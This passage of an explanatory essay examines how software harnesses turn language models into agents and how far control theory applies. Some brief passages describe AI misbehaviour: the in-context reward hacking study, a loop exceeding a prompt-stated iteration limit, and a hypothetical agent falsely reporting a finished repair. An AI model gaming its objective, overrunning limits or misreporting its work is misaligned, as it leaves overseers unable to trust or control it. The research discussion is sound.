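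Convergence under rewriting need not contradict the cycles in Wang's experiment, because Wang and colleagues compared wording and Tacheny compared meaning. A sentence that alternates between "safeguard" and "protection" barely changes in meaning. The instructions also differed. Tacheny calls both of these loops "agentic", although each acts only on its own text.

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, asked how much outside text it takes to push such a loop off course. Kaplanski ran GPT-4o-mini in 30-step loops and varied the rule that builds the next context. In append mode, the program adds each output to a growing transcript. In replace mode, it keeps only the latest output. In dialog mode, the outputs form a conversation with roles. Kaplanski then used a clustering program to group the texts by similarity and see where each run ended up.

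Without inserted text, two runs in append mode from the same prompt ended in different groups about 35% of the time, through random sampling alone. Inserting about 40 tokens of text that fitted the topic raised this rate to roughly half. With larger insertions it levelled off near 67%, so insertions added at most about 32 percentage points to the rate from random sampling.

Whether the change lasted depended on how much of the transcript the program kept. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, just 16% or so of runs moved to a new group and were still there at the end, because the inserted text had usually been cut by then. When it kept the whole transcript, about half of the runs did so after a 1,500-token insertion, and 75 to 80% were outside their original group.

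In replace mode, nearly every insertion changed the outcome at first, because the program overwrote the draft with the inserted text, which made a change certain. Kaplanski then let the model take in the insertion for one round while the program kept the model's own output as the next draft, and the share of insertions that changed the outcome fell to between 12 and 32%. Kaplanski concludes that a loop's stability depends on the model and the update rule together. The main evidence comes from one model, with a partial repetition on another from the same company, and the texts are grouped by similarity, not correctness. Still, the comparison between transcripts changes the rule and keeps the model the same, which is the right way to separate their effects.

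### The environment loop and a test for it

If a program only returns a model's own tokens or drafts, the starting text, the instructions, the weights and the random draws settle everything that comes back. In an environment loop, something else has a say:

a(n) = the action, chosen from everything in the context so far

e(n+1) = the state of the environment after that action

o(n+1) = what the system observes of e(n+1), which goes into the context

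Suppose a model deletes a line from a program that it has seen only in part. Running the program can show whether another file depended on that line, which the model can't determine by revising its own text, however many times it tries. This is also why the distinction between revising text and getting outside feedback matters for risk. Pan, Jones and colleagues, in *Feedback Loops With LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, gave models tasks in text-based environments where they could act and get feedback. At test time, these loops raised the measured objective, and harmful side effects rose with it.

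To find out whether observations matter to a system, we can run it once with the true observations and once with fixed ones written before the run, and see whether its later actions change. Suppose a coding agent edits a date function and runs the tests. In the first run, it sees the true result, that two tests fail, and opens the file again. In the second, it sees "all tests passed" whatever it has done, and stops. Jamming the thermometer was the same test applied to the heater.

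The fixed observations have to differ from the true ones. A thermometer jammed at 20 makes no difference on a day when the room would stay at 20 anyway. Chance is a bigger problem. Kaplanski's undisturbed runs ended differently about a third of the time. A fair test needs many runs of each kind, including pairs in which nobody changed anything. It should compare actions, such as which file the agent edits next, rather than exact wording. As Kaplanski's replace mode shows, it must also not count the false observation as part of the behaviour, or it will find a change every time.

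The test also covers only half of the loop, whether observations affect actions. The heater with the outdoor thermometer passes because a jammed reading changes its setting, but the heater doesn't affect the weather, so there is no loop. The other half can be tested by swapping one action for another and seeing whether the next true observation changes.

A reasoning model without tools receives no observations after the prompt, so there are none to replace. It may still write thousands of tokens, propose an answer, reject it and try again. The experiment by Jaca and colleagues suggests that altering one token in its reasoning would change much of the later text. That would demonstrate the token loop, because the altered token was the model's own output rather than an observation. Even if the reasoning contains the sentence "I ran the tests and they pass", no tests have run. A model trained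 with reinforcement learning to use tools also receives no observations after the prompt if no program carries out its tool calls.

Whether a language model's own text counts as its environment depends largely on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the boundary surrounds only the network, the text is outside it, and every token is both an action and an observation. But by that standard, a program that prints 1, takes in the 1, prints 2 and so on to 100 also acts on an environment. The model's text is like the paper a person uses for long division, which contains only what that person wrote. Rereading the paper may reveal a mistake in the arithmetic, but it can't reveal whether a door is locked. So a model without an environment loop may still catch some of its own errors, and whether revision improves its answers is a question for experiments.

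With a chatbot, the user can close the loop. Suppose a user's printer shows a red light, and the chatbot suggests restarting it. The user types "Still red", and the chatbot suggests checking the paper tray. Replacing "Still red" with a fixed "That worked, thanks" would change the chatbot's next reply, so its observations affect its later actions. Its actions usually affect its later observations too, because what the user reports depends on what the chatbot suggested. While the user keeps trying things and reporting back, the printer is part of the chatbot's environment. Since there is also a task, the chatbot then meets the engineering definition of an agent.

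This doesn't make every chatbot an agent. If a user pastes in ten unrelated questions without regard to the replies, the model gets new text, but none of it results from what the model wrote. The same is true if a researcher replays the user's side of an old conversation to a new model. Such conversations look like any other on the screen. Whether a conversation is a closed loop depends on how the person or program at the other end produces the next input, which nobody can determine by inspecting the model.

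### Has the loop already closed?

A 2023 debate centered on this point. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to keep the errors small, either by changing its expectations or by changing the world. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit gives the example of someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea and isn't. The person can drop the expectation or pick up the cup. Kulveit adds that the theory's account of perception is fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, while its account of action is more disputed.

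*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) concludes that the theory also fits language models, since they predict their input too, except that the models of the time lacked a tight loop from acting in the world to perceiving the effects. Their outputs do have effects, as Kulveit explains in the interview, because people post them on the internet or act on them. But the loop from those effects back to the model's learning is either not closed or very slow. Someone who moves a hand sees it move immediately, while a model's text can come back when a company trains a later model on data that includes it. An earlier essay by Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, compares GPT to a listener in a cave who overhears human conversations, more and more of which GPT itself has written.

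This slow path is real, but it probably doesn't make any particular model an agent, because the later training run produces a different model. If someone replaced all the web pages that responded to a model's output with fixed text, the running model would behave the same, though its successor might turn out differently. The loop includes a series of models, the company that trains them and everyone who writes on the internet.

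Tschantz replied to the essay that "There is a sense in which this loop is already closed". On this view, the context window is the model's sensory interface, which it both observes and acts on, and the environment is whatever else writes there, such as a human user. Both can be right, because Tschantz is talking about the context and Kulveit about learning. A user's answer may affect the model's next reply within seconds without changing its weights.

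Tschantz gives the example of a model that writes a history of human tools while an outside process occasionally inserts unlikely words. The model responds by steering the text back towards something more probable. If the words concern bronze, it moves on to the Bronze Age. This is a good description of a system that responds to disturbances. But if the outside process inserts its words regardless of what the model has written, the model doesn't affect what arrives from outside, just as the outdoor thermometer doesn't affect the weather it measures. The only complete loop runs through the model's own tokens.

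Tschantz sees part of this difficulty. Actions in such loops usually influence an environment, which then produces the observations, while a language model writes directly into what it observes. Tschantz's counterexample is a model that causes the user's answer by asking a question. The answer comes from someone else and depends on what the model wrote, as the replacement test requires. A program that runs the model's commands and returns the results would also count as part of the environment in Tschantz's sense. That environment is empty if only the sampler writes to the context.

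## How does software turn a language model into an agent?

In a coding agent, both the sampler and the harness write to the context. Some of what the harness adds comes from files and programs that the model's earlier output has changed.

### One cycle

A run begins when the harness stores the user's task together with standing instructions, a list of tools, some permissions and an empty history. From then on it repeats a short program:

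```
repeat
    context = build_context(state)
    output  = draw a reply from the model, given context
    if output contains no tool call
        show output to the user and stop
    if the permissions allow the call
        result = execute(call)
    else
        result = "blocked"
    state = update(state, output, result)
    if steps so far = step limit
        stop
```

The model is involved only in the second line of the loop. It still outputs only text, but the context describes a format for requesting an action by giving the name of a tool and its inputs. An output in that format is a tool call. In OpenAI's worked example for Codex, the call specifies the "shell" tool and a command that prints the project's README file.

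The harness parses the call to extract the tool's name and inputs. Then it runs the command, which may change the environment, and adds both the call and the result to the history. If the command fails, the error message is the result. The model usually runs on a provider's server, and the harness queries it over the internet from a separate computing environment (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026, *Inference After Coding Agents*).

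In symbols, with s(n) for the state that the harness has stored before the nth call:

c(s(n)) = the context that the harness builds from that state

a(n) = an output drawn from π( · | c(s(n))), the model's probabilities for that context

o(n+1) = the observation that comes back after the harness carries out a(n)

s(n+1) = U(s(n), a(n), o(n+1)), where U is the harness's update rule

The function π is the model's policy. The environment has its own state, which is usually much larger than s and affects s only through o. A project may have thousands of files even if the agent has read only two. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the environment as a partly observable process and lets the agent's policy depend on the whole history of observations and actions, because the agent can't see the true state.

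Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Policy Distillation*, use nearly the same notation, but their s covers the complete configuration of the running system, including permissions and the remaining budget. They write the probability of an entire run as a product over its steps:

P(run) = product over n of π(a(n) | c(s(n))) × T(s(n+1) | s(n), a(n))

The first factor comes from the model. The second, T, is the probability of the next state given the current state and the action, and it comes from the harness and the tools. If the tools are fully predictable, every T is 1, and a run of five outputs, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.59. The agent's chance of success may be higher because other runs can also finish the task. Rewriting the context-building function c can change the probability of every run without changing π.

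Sources differ slightly on whether the loop is part of the harness. Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, give the formula Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness), which treats the loop as something added to the harness. Macedo says software must have four things to count as an agent harness: a loop, a tool interface, context management, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. In the pseudocode above, the loop is part of the harness.

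### The origin of the pattern

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pattern of alternating reasoning and action. Researchers had already used language models to choose actions, as in WebGPT, which searched the web to answer questions. Others had prompted models to reason step by step without acting. ReAct combined the two by expanding the set of actions to include any piece of language. A "thought" is an action that only adds text to the context, where later outputs can draw on it. It changes nothing in the environment and returns no observation.

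Yao and colleagues did this mainly by prompting Google's PaLM-540B, without changing its weights. For questions about facts in Wikipedia, they wrote three to six worked examples by hand that alternated between thoughts, actions and observations. The model could take three actions: search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or end the run with an answer. Removing the thoughts lowered scores slightly on these tasks, from 27.4% to 25.7% exactly correct answers on the question set HotpotQA and from 60.9% to 58.9% accuracy on the fact-checking set Fever.

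Researchers disagree about why the ReAct prompts worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts in AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, and attributed the performance to how closely the worked examples resembled the task, rather than to alternating thoughts with actions. This is a serious objection to ReAct's explanation, at least for that game, but it does not challenge the cycle of action and observation, which has become standard. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven use a ReAct loop as their main control structure. Eleven combine several kinds of loop, such as retrying a whole task or searching through a tree of possible repairs.

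### A repair in five cycles

Suppose a library's lending program has a test that checks two one-month loans. A book lent on 31 January 2026 should be due on 28 February, and a book lent on 15 December should be due on 15 January. The test fails, and a user asks a coding agent to fix the program without changing the tests.

The harness in this invented example has three tools, which run a test, read a file and edit a file. An edit has to quote the exact passage it replaces, and the harness runs all the tests after every edit. To keep the context short, it drops a test result when a newer one arrives, and the text of a file once an edit has changed it.

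| Cycle | What the context contains | What the model writes | What comes back | What the harness drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool list, task | Run the due-date test | Error for 31 January: "day is out of range for month", in dates.py | All but the last 20 lines of the test log |
| 2 | The same, plus call 1 and the January error | Read dates.py | A function that adds 1 to the month and keeps the day | Nothing |
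| 3 | The same, plus call 2 and the text of dates.py | Edit: if the next month is too short, use its last day | Error for 15 December: "bad month number 13" | The January error and the old text of dates.py |
| 4 | Instructions, tool list, task, calls 1 to 3, the December error | Edit: after month 12, go to month 1 of the next year | All tests pass | The December error |
| 5 | Instructions, tool list, task, calls 1 to 4, the passing result | A message to the user, with no tool call | Nothing, because the harness ends the run | |

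The December fault was there from the start, but the test stops at its first error and checks the January loan first. A careful programmer could have foreseen the fault by reading dates.py. The edit in cycle 3 doesn't fix it, and the new error message shows it.

By cycle 4, the context no longer contains the January error or the original file. The model can still write the second edit because its first edit is in the history and includes the current text of the function. Any thought it wrote in cycle 3, such as "February has no 31st", also remains. As the run goes on, the model's own writing makes up more and more of the context.

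Most of what was dropped here would usually still be in the context this early in a real run. OpenAI's Codex builds each new context by adding to the end of the previous one, so that OpenAI's servers can reuse their computation for the earlier part. When the context gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. In the versions that *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tested, Claude Code compacted its context at about 80% of a 200,000-token window, and Codex at about 90% of a 272,000-token one. Agents differ a good deal in what they keep, and Rombaut counted seven compaction strategies.

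### The same repair without observations

Suppose instead that the harness carries out every call as before but returns only the word "Done". The first context is the same, so the model's probabilities for its first output are the same, and it may well run the test again. But nothing in the context then mentions dates.py, so the next call might read loans.py, which is a reasonable guess for a lending program. To edit the file, the model has to quote a passage it has never received, and whatever it makes up will probably match nothing in the file. When the edit fails, the model still receives "Done", and the run ends with a message that the program now works, although no file has changed.

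That is a harsh version of the experiment, because an open-loop plan can start from good information. Suppose the model receives the first two results, then writes the remaining steps as a fixed list: edit dates.py, run the tests, tell the user that the repair is finished. The edit works for January, but the test fails for December, and the step that reports a finished repair still runs.

A stronger model might have covered December in its first edit, and then the fixed list would have succeeded. An open-loop plan fails at the first surprise it doesn't allow for, but a better plan allows for more of them. Agentless, a real system for repairing software, relies on such a plan. It follows a fixed sequence: find the fault, write a repair and validate it. Rombaut classes it as a pipeline with no feedback loop, but *SWE-MILE* (2026) still describes its performance as competitive.

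Such comparisons are practical with real agents because the model keeps nothing between runs, so one can restore the files, keep the harness fixed and start again. Gunsilius and colleagues did this with agents that analyse data, giving them different subsamples of the same dataset. Using data from a well-known economics paper, they asked the agents for the most statistically compelling result. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis again when the subsample made that analysis look favourable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis. Both agents could look at results before deciding, but only GPT-6.1-Sol's choice of analysis visibly depended on them.

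### Where memory, goals, permissions and stopping rules are

Guo and colleagues list which components carry out each of the five operations in their definition of an agent. They list parts of the harness under all five operations, and the model only under reasoning and decision-making.

The division is clearest for memory. The weights contain general knowledge, such as how to find the last day of a month in Python, and everything about the library's program is in the harness's storage or in the files. OpenAI's servers let a request refer back to an earlier response, but Codex instead sends the history each time, so that every request is self-contained. Notes can also last from one run to the next. In the experiments of *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), Claude Code saved notes in files during one run, and in a later run those notes helped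 it skip a directory it didn't need to translate.

An agent usually receives its goal as a sentence. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* places goals and success criteria in the task prompt, which is part of the harness. Codex also has a planning tool that lets the model write and revise a list of steps. The heater finds its distance from its goal by subtraction, but the coding agent's harness doesn't measure how far the program is from what the user wants. The tests cover only some of the user's wishes.

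Permissions can be stated in text, enforced by code, or both. Codex's context includes a message that describes which folders it may write to and when it should ask the user before running a command. A sandbox, a restricted area for running programs, enforces limits on the shell tool. OpenAI says this sandbox doesn't cover tools from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) describes enforcement as a gate, a function that takes a proposed action and returns either an action or nothing. In the library example, "leave the tests alone" is only text. If the harness also made the test files read-only, any edit the model attempted would fail.

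*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* compares limits enforced in software with limits stated only in prompts, in systems where one agent writes code and another reviews it. CodeScribe enforced its limits in software. A similar loop built on Claude Code stated them only in the prompts, and its writing phases often ran past the limit of 30 iterations, with one reaching 67. The Claude Code loop ran only three times, so the comparison shows that a limit stated in a prompt can fail, but not how often.

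Permissions get more complicated when agents start other agents. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, a sub-agent in Claude Code can have its own list of tools, turn limit and permission mode. Stopping the parent also stops the sub-agent, but not the reverse. The harness suppresses requests for permission from background sub-agents, so it must set their permissions in advance.

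Both the model and the harness need to be able to end a run. The model usually does so by writing a message without a tool call, which may be an answer or a question to the user. The harness does so when the run reaches a limit. Yao and colleagues found that their model sometimes repeated the same thoughts and actions without making progress, and they stopped runs after five or seven steps, depending on the task.

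Neither rule checks whether the task is complete, though a harness can add such a check. In a small example from Zhu and colleagues, the harness requires the agent to look up item 42 before it answers. The harness blocks any final answer until the lookup returns its result, the value 7. The model may have no direct information about this requirement, and if the history doesn't make it clear, the model can stop too early or repeat a lookup it has already done.

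### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls this division between a learned model and the engineered software that runs it the Cartesian cut. The name comes from Descartes, who separated mind from body, but the paper applies it to a boundary inside the control system and makes no claim about minds. The model, or learned core, produces text, and the runtime turns some of that text into actions. They are connected by a narrow channel of prompts, structured data and tool calls. In a strong form of the cut, the runtime holds the permissions, stopping rules, retry rules and memory formats, and the model gets information about them only when the runtime writes it into the context.

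The paper describes brains as layers of feedback control in which prediction developed because it improved action, and prediction, memory and movement are densely connected. Developers build language-model agents in the opposite order, first training a predictor on text and then adding control around it.

This order has a large advantage because the text already records the results of human control. A manual or a corrected program contains solutions that an agent would otherwise have to discover by trial and error. The narrow interface also lets developers replace a tool without retraining the model, log every call, limit how often a tool runs and confine risky commands to a sandbox. In the library example, a log of the four tool calls is enough to reconstruct everything the agent did to the program.

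The interface also loses information in both directions. Suppose that in cycle 3 the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to using the last day of February and 0.45 to moving on to 1 March. The tool call contains only the option that the sampler drew, so the harness treats it the same as an option with a probability of 0.99. In the other direction, the harness passes only the last 20 lines of the test log to the model, so any useful information in earlier lines is lost.

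A second drawback is sensitivity to the wrapper, the paper's word for the software around the model. Small changes to a prompt, a tool description or a memory format can change an agent's behaviour even when the task is the same. A poor wrapper may therefore hide what a model can do, and a minor fix may suddenly reveal it. The paper considers this a safety risk because it makes the effects of deployment harder to predict.

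The paper also warns that the text passing through the interface is less informative than it looks, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its output. A model trained mostly on records of other people's actions may also be poor at predicting what its own actions will do in a particular environment, or at recovering when they go wrong.

These arguments rest on other researchers' findings, but Zhu and colleagues provide some independent evidence that the hidden control state matters. In a harness called Pi, an unadapted 8-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 3.1% of 583 tasks and scored 19.9% for compliance with the harness's rules. They then trained the model on actions the harness had checked and trained it to predict the harness's control state. Task success rose to 23.0% and compliance to 49.2%. Much of the gain came from the checked actions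 alone, so not all of it reflects better knowledge of the control state. Even the trained model often broke the rules.

The interface is narrow mainly in how often, and in what form, the model and the runtime can exchange information. It puts less of a limit on what a single action can do, because one tool call can contain a whole program, and that program can run for hours with its own fast feedback loop. For example, a model could write the heater's controller in a few lines and let it run.

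*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* sets out three design paths, which differ in where they place control. In the first, bounded services, the model plans, forecasts or checks, while people and institutions keep the authority to act. In the library example, it would suggest an edit and a programmer would decide whether to make it. The paper's examples include Scientist AI, a proposal by Bengio and colleagues for systems that explain the world and state their uncertainty instead of acting in it. The danger is that such a system can still gain control through its advice. It can persuade people, and a programmer who approves every suggestion without reading it is no longer exercising control.

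Cartesian agents, the second path, are today's combination of a learned model and an engineered harness. They are quick to build and easy to monitor, but they suffer from the sensitivity and loss of information already described, and their errors build up over long tasks.

Integrated agents, the third path, would learn more of the control themselves, including when to stop, what to remember and how to recover. The paper cites MuZero and Dreamer, programs that learn a model of their environment and use it to choose actions, and newer systems that turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. Such agents might cope better with disturbances and depend less on the details of a wrapper. But they are harder to build for open-ended settings, because they need a lot of varied experience. They would also be harder to supervise, because a rule in the weights can't be read or changed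 like a line of code.

The paper treats these as regions of a continuous range, and doesn't place a system in that range by how its model was trained. A model trained by trial and error with tools is still the core of a Cartesian agent if the harness keeps the permissions, memory and stopping rules. But such training can weaken the cut between model and harness in practice. When developers reward a model for the outcome of long runs, it may learn its own habits for choosing tools and ending a task, so the harness's rules for those decisions have less effect. Companies may also sell the model and harness as one product, which hides the cut.

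The paper predicts that control will keep moving into the weights unless someone deliberately resists the shift, and that this will improve performance and reduce outside oversight. It adds that the pressure to move control into the weights would ease if Cartesian agents were found to work reliably over long tasks regardless of the details of their wrappers.

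## How much of control theory carries over to language-model agents?

Whether an agent works reliably over a long task depends partly on its stability, in the engineering sense. Control theory can determine stability exactly for systems like the heated room. Several papers from 2026 apply its vocabulary to language-model agents, and some of their claims follow from proofs while others are analogies. The effect of delay illustrates the difference.

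### A loop with old readings

Let x be a number that a controller has to bring to a target r. At each step, the controller corrects a share k of the remaining error:

x(t+1) = x(t) + k × (r − x(t))

If e stands for the error r − x, this becomes e(t+1) = (1 − k) × e(t). The error shrinks as long as 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, which means k must lie between 0 and 2. At k = 1 the error disappears in one step, and between 1 and 2 the controller overshoots but still settles.

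Now suppose each reading arrives one step late:

x(t+1) = x(t) + k × (r − x(t−1))

The error now follows e(t+1) = e(t) − k × e(t−1). Trying solutions of the form e(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + k = 0. When k is above 1/4, both solutions are complex numbers of size √k, so the error oscillates around zero and the size of its swings changes by a factor of √k per step. The loop therefore settles only if k is between 0 and 1.

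Here is what happens at k = 1.2 when the error starts at 10:

| Step | Error with current readings | Error with readings one step old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −14 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −11.6 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 19.1 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −25.5 |
| 11 | 0.00 | 33.3 |

The two columns differ only in the age of the information. Smaller corrections fix the problem but work more slowly. With the delay, the error shrinks fastest at k = 0.25, when it roughly halves at each step.

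A coding agent can have the same problem. Suppose the library's program sets every due date one day late. The agent sees this in a test result and corrects the dates by moving them a day earlier. But the tests are slow, so the next context still contains the old result, and the agent moves the dates a day earlier again. If it always corrects exactly the error it last received (k = 1), the dates cycle indefinitely through late, right, early, early, right and late.

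This calculation is only an illustration. Most faults in a program aren't numbers and an edit has no k, so the limit of 1 has no meaning for a coding agent. The agent's context also contains the edit it has just made, whereas the formula doesn't account for the last correction. If the harness labels each test result with the version of the program it came from, a capable model can work out that the result is out of date, and wait. An engineer could fix the numerical loop in a similar way, by letting the controller remember its last correction and subtract it from the old error. The calculation is still a good reason to check how old an agent's observations are.

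### Stability, drift and lag

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper about benchmarks, takes the comparison much further. It describes a running agent as a closed loop and names three quantities that determine its reliability over long tasks: stability, context drift and control lag.

For stability, let s(t) be the agent's state, which in their paper means its context and stored memory, and let V(s) be the distance from that state to the nearest state consistent with the goal. A run is stable if

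E[V(s(t+1)) | s(t)] ≤ V(s(t)) at every step

In other words, the distance never grows on average. The idea comes from Lyapunov's method, a standard way of proving stability. You look for a quantity, rather like energy, that can only fall as the system runs. If you find one, you can show that the system settles without having to calculate its path.

In the heated room, the distance is the number of degrees from the resting temperature. For an agent, Zhang and colleagues ask for an "appropriate task-specific distance measure" but don't supply one, and whether the agent counts as stable depends heavily on which measure is used. Suppose the distance is the number of failing tests. A programmer who replaces an old component may break thirty tests before repairing them all, and that run counts as unstable although it succeeds. An agent that never edits anything counts as stable because the number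 of failing tests stays the same.

The probability that the run will fail is not a better distance, even though it is zero once the agent has reached the goal and high when success is unlikely. By the rules of probability, the current probability of failure always equals the average of what it will be after the next step. If the state contains everything relevant, every agent therefore satisfies the condition exactly, including the useless ones. The state in the paper leaves out the environment, so the distance can reflect only what the harness has recorded about the program, not the program itself.

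Context drift has a different problem. Zhang and colleagues encode the context with a fixed embedding model, which turns text into vectors, and call the resulting distribution p(t). Drift is

δ(t) = D_KL(p(t) ‖ p(0))

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. But encoding one whole context usually gives one vector, not a distribution. If we treat that vector as a distribution concentrated on a single point, the drift is zero while the vector stays the same and infinite as soon as it changes at all. We could instead cut the context into passages and estimate a distribution from their vectors, but then the answer depends on how we cut and smooth, and the definition doesn't settle either.

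Drift in this sense isn't always bad. The agent in the library example had to read dates.py to make the repair, and doing so moved its context away from its starting point. For practical use, Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the share of the task-relevant files, tests and constraints that the context contains. This measure is clear once someone has listed the relevant items. But reading a needed file raises this share and may raise the drift too, so the simpler measure may not be a substitute for the original.

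Control lag, the easiest of the three to define, is the number of steps between the harness detecting an anomaly, such as a failed command, and a corrective signal reaching the model. If the harness detects the failure at step 7 and the model receives the correction at step 9, the lag is 2. Because the count starts at detection, an undetected fault has no lag, and a harness could lower its average by detecting only the easy faults.

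In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of three models under three harnesses but did not estimate any of these quantities. Their most elaborate harness checked for drift every five steps, but they report no values from these checks. They recommend that future experiments measure, among other things, how often an agent returns to useful work within 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps of a detected anomaly, which would be useful to know whether or not the control theory is right.

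They also describe a test, which they haven't run, that would shuffle the retrieved passages in the context or change the numbers in tool results by a few per cent, then check whether the agent's final output changes out of proportion. They regard such sensitivity as characteristic of closed-loop systems. This is odd, because good feedback usually makes a system less sensitive, as it did for the room with the open window. Jaca and colleagues also found great sensitivity in a model that had no environment loop. The test would be more informative as a comparison between harnesses, which the paper also suggests. If the output varied less with the harness that had more checks, under the same disturbances, the checks would be reducing sensitivity as feedback should.

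*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a scheme for governing agents in companies, borrows more terms from control theory. It treats the user's intent as the setpoint and the traces and evaluations of a run as the sensor. It also recommends "anti-windup" for an agent's context. Windup can happen in a heater controlled partly by the sum of past errors. If the heater is already at full power and the room is still cold, the sum keeps growing, and the heater then stays on long after the room is warm. Engineers prevent this by limiting the sum. The paper compares the sum to failed attempts that pile up in the context, and advises trimming them to prevent repeated retries. The advice may well be sound, but a list of failed attempts isn't a sum, and it may also help the model avoid repeating them, so the benefit of trimming has to be tested by experiment and can't be derived from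 the theory of windup.

### Which part is the controller?

Zhang and colleagues treat the harness as the controller and the model as a policy it governs. They call the model "open-loop" because it receives only what the harness puts into the context and remembers nothing between calls. They conclude that an agent's response to anomalies is a property of the harness and doesn't improve with a better model.

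In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy is usually the controller, because it chooses actions based on observations, and the environment is what it controls. On that view, the harness provides much of the connection between them and some of the control.

*When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), describes three areas where control theory and language-model research meet. In the first, language models help engineers design controllers. In the second, which includes the work on reachability by prompting, researchers use control methods to steer a model through its prompts, parameters or internal activations. In the third, researchers analyse the model itself as a system with an internal state. The survey also describes training on human feedback as a control loop in which the learning algorithm is the controller.

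| Account | Controller | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, usually | The policy | The environment |
| Zhang and colleagues | The harness | The model's behaviour over a run |
| Bhargava and colleagues | The writer of the prompt | The model |
| Nosrati and colleagues, on training with human feedback | The learning algorithm | The model during training |

These accounts can all be right because they draw their boundaries in different places for different purposes. Problems arise when a conclusion depends on the choice of labels. The heater's formula fits the same description and still works in a closed loop. The minimal harness that Zhang and colleagues call open-loop still returns raw error messages to the model, which closes the loop in the ordinary sense.

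The claim about recovery doesn't follow either. In the library example, the harness passed the December error to the model, but the model wrote the edit that fixed it. A weaker model could have received the same error and repeated its January edit. A harness can recover from some errors alone, for example by restoring an earlier version of the files, but what happens next depends on the model.

Even in the heated room, stability depends on the whole loop, not just the controller. With a rule that adds 1 unit of heat per degree of error, the room settles quickly. If someone installs a heater twice as powerful and leaves the rule unchanged, the temperature swings grow just as they did when the rule's 0.5 became 2.

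### When an agent can change the controller

Exact results are easiest to get when the model does its work before the loop starts running. Nosrati and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-R1 designed a controller for a simple system with the transfer function 10/(s² + 2s + 10), a standard way of writing how its output responds to its input. The model proposed weights of 10.25 on the error, 48.6 on the accumulated error and 1.4 on the error's rate of change. The behaviour of the resulting loop depends on the polynomial

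s³ + 16s² + 112.5s + 486

The loop is stable because all the coefficients are positive and 16 × 112.5 is greater than 486. The proof would be the same if the weights had come from a textbook or been chosen at random. The language model wasn't part of the loop, so the proof didn't have to cover it.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider the harder case, in which an AI changes the controller of a physical system while it is running. They define agency as the authority to make such changes, and distinguish five levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

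1. The controller is fixed.
2. The agent adapts the controller's parameters and builds up memory.
3. The agent chooses between existing controllers or tools.
4. The agent rearranges the components, for example by inserting a planner.
5. The agent changes the goal or produces new designs.

By this definition, the heater with its fixed rule is autonomous but has no agency. A coding agent that chooses its own tools is at level 3 or above.

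The main result is that these kinds of authority compete for the same margin of stability. Suppose V measures the system's distance from rest, and falls at a rate γ when nobody touches the controller. Adapting the parameters at a speed of up to ρ can reduce this rate to γ − Lρ, where L says how sensitive V is to the parameters. Switching from one controller to another can multiply V by a factor of up to ν. If switches come every τ seconds on average, then over a long time T, V changes by at most roughly

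ν^(T/τ) × e^(−(γ − Lρ)T)

This shrinks towards zero if γ is greater than Lρ and

τ > ln ν / (γ − Lρ)

So an agent that adapts faster has to switch less often. Delay also requires longer waits between switches, since with a maximum delay D and no adaptation the rate falls to γ − βD, where β is the system's sensitivity to delay. This agrees with the calculation about old readings, where the delayed loop needed gentler corrections.

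Eslami and Yu tried this out in simulations of a small system with two controllers, each of them stable when used alone. With γ = 0.609, ν = 2.2 and no adaptation or delay, the formula requires 1.30 seconds between switches. The paper puts the simulated boundary near 1.2 seconds in one place and near 1.35 in another. They then combined adaptation, delay and switching into a single budget:

margin = γ − Lρ − βD − ln ν / τ

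In one simulation the margin was 0.609 − 0.120 − 0.075 − 0.197 = 0.217, and the system settled. In another it was −4.662, and the system diverged. The paper calls the sign of the margin a reliable early indicator of instability, but two simulations, one with a margin far below zero, don't establish that. The paper's conditions are also sufficient but not necessary for stability. A positive margin guarantees stability if the assumptions hold, but a system with a negative margin may still be stable.

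As printed, the theorem behind the combined budget has assumptions that contradict each other. One makes V at least proportional to the squared size of the whole state, including the adapted parameters. Another requires that, when the parameters are frozen, the motion of the remaining variables reduce V at a rate proportional to V. But if the parameters are frozen at any nonzero value, V has a positive minimum, and at that minimum no motion of the other variables can reduce it. The theorem about adaptation and switching avoids this problem because its V measures only the physical state. A similar change would probably repair the combined theorem.

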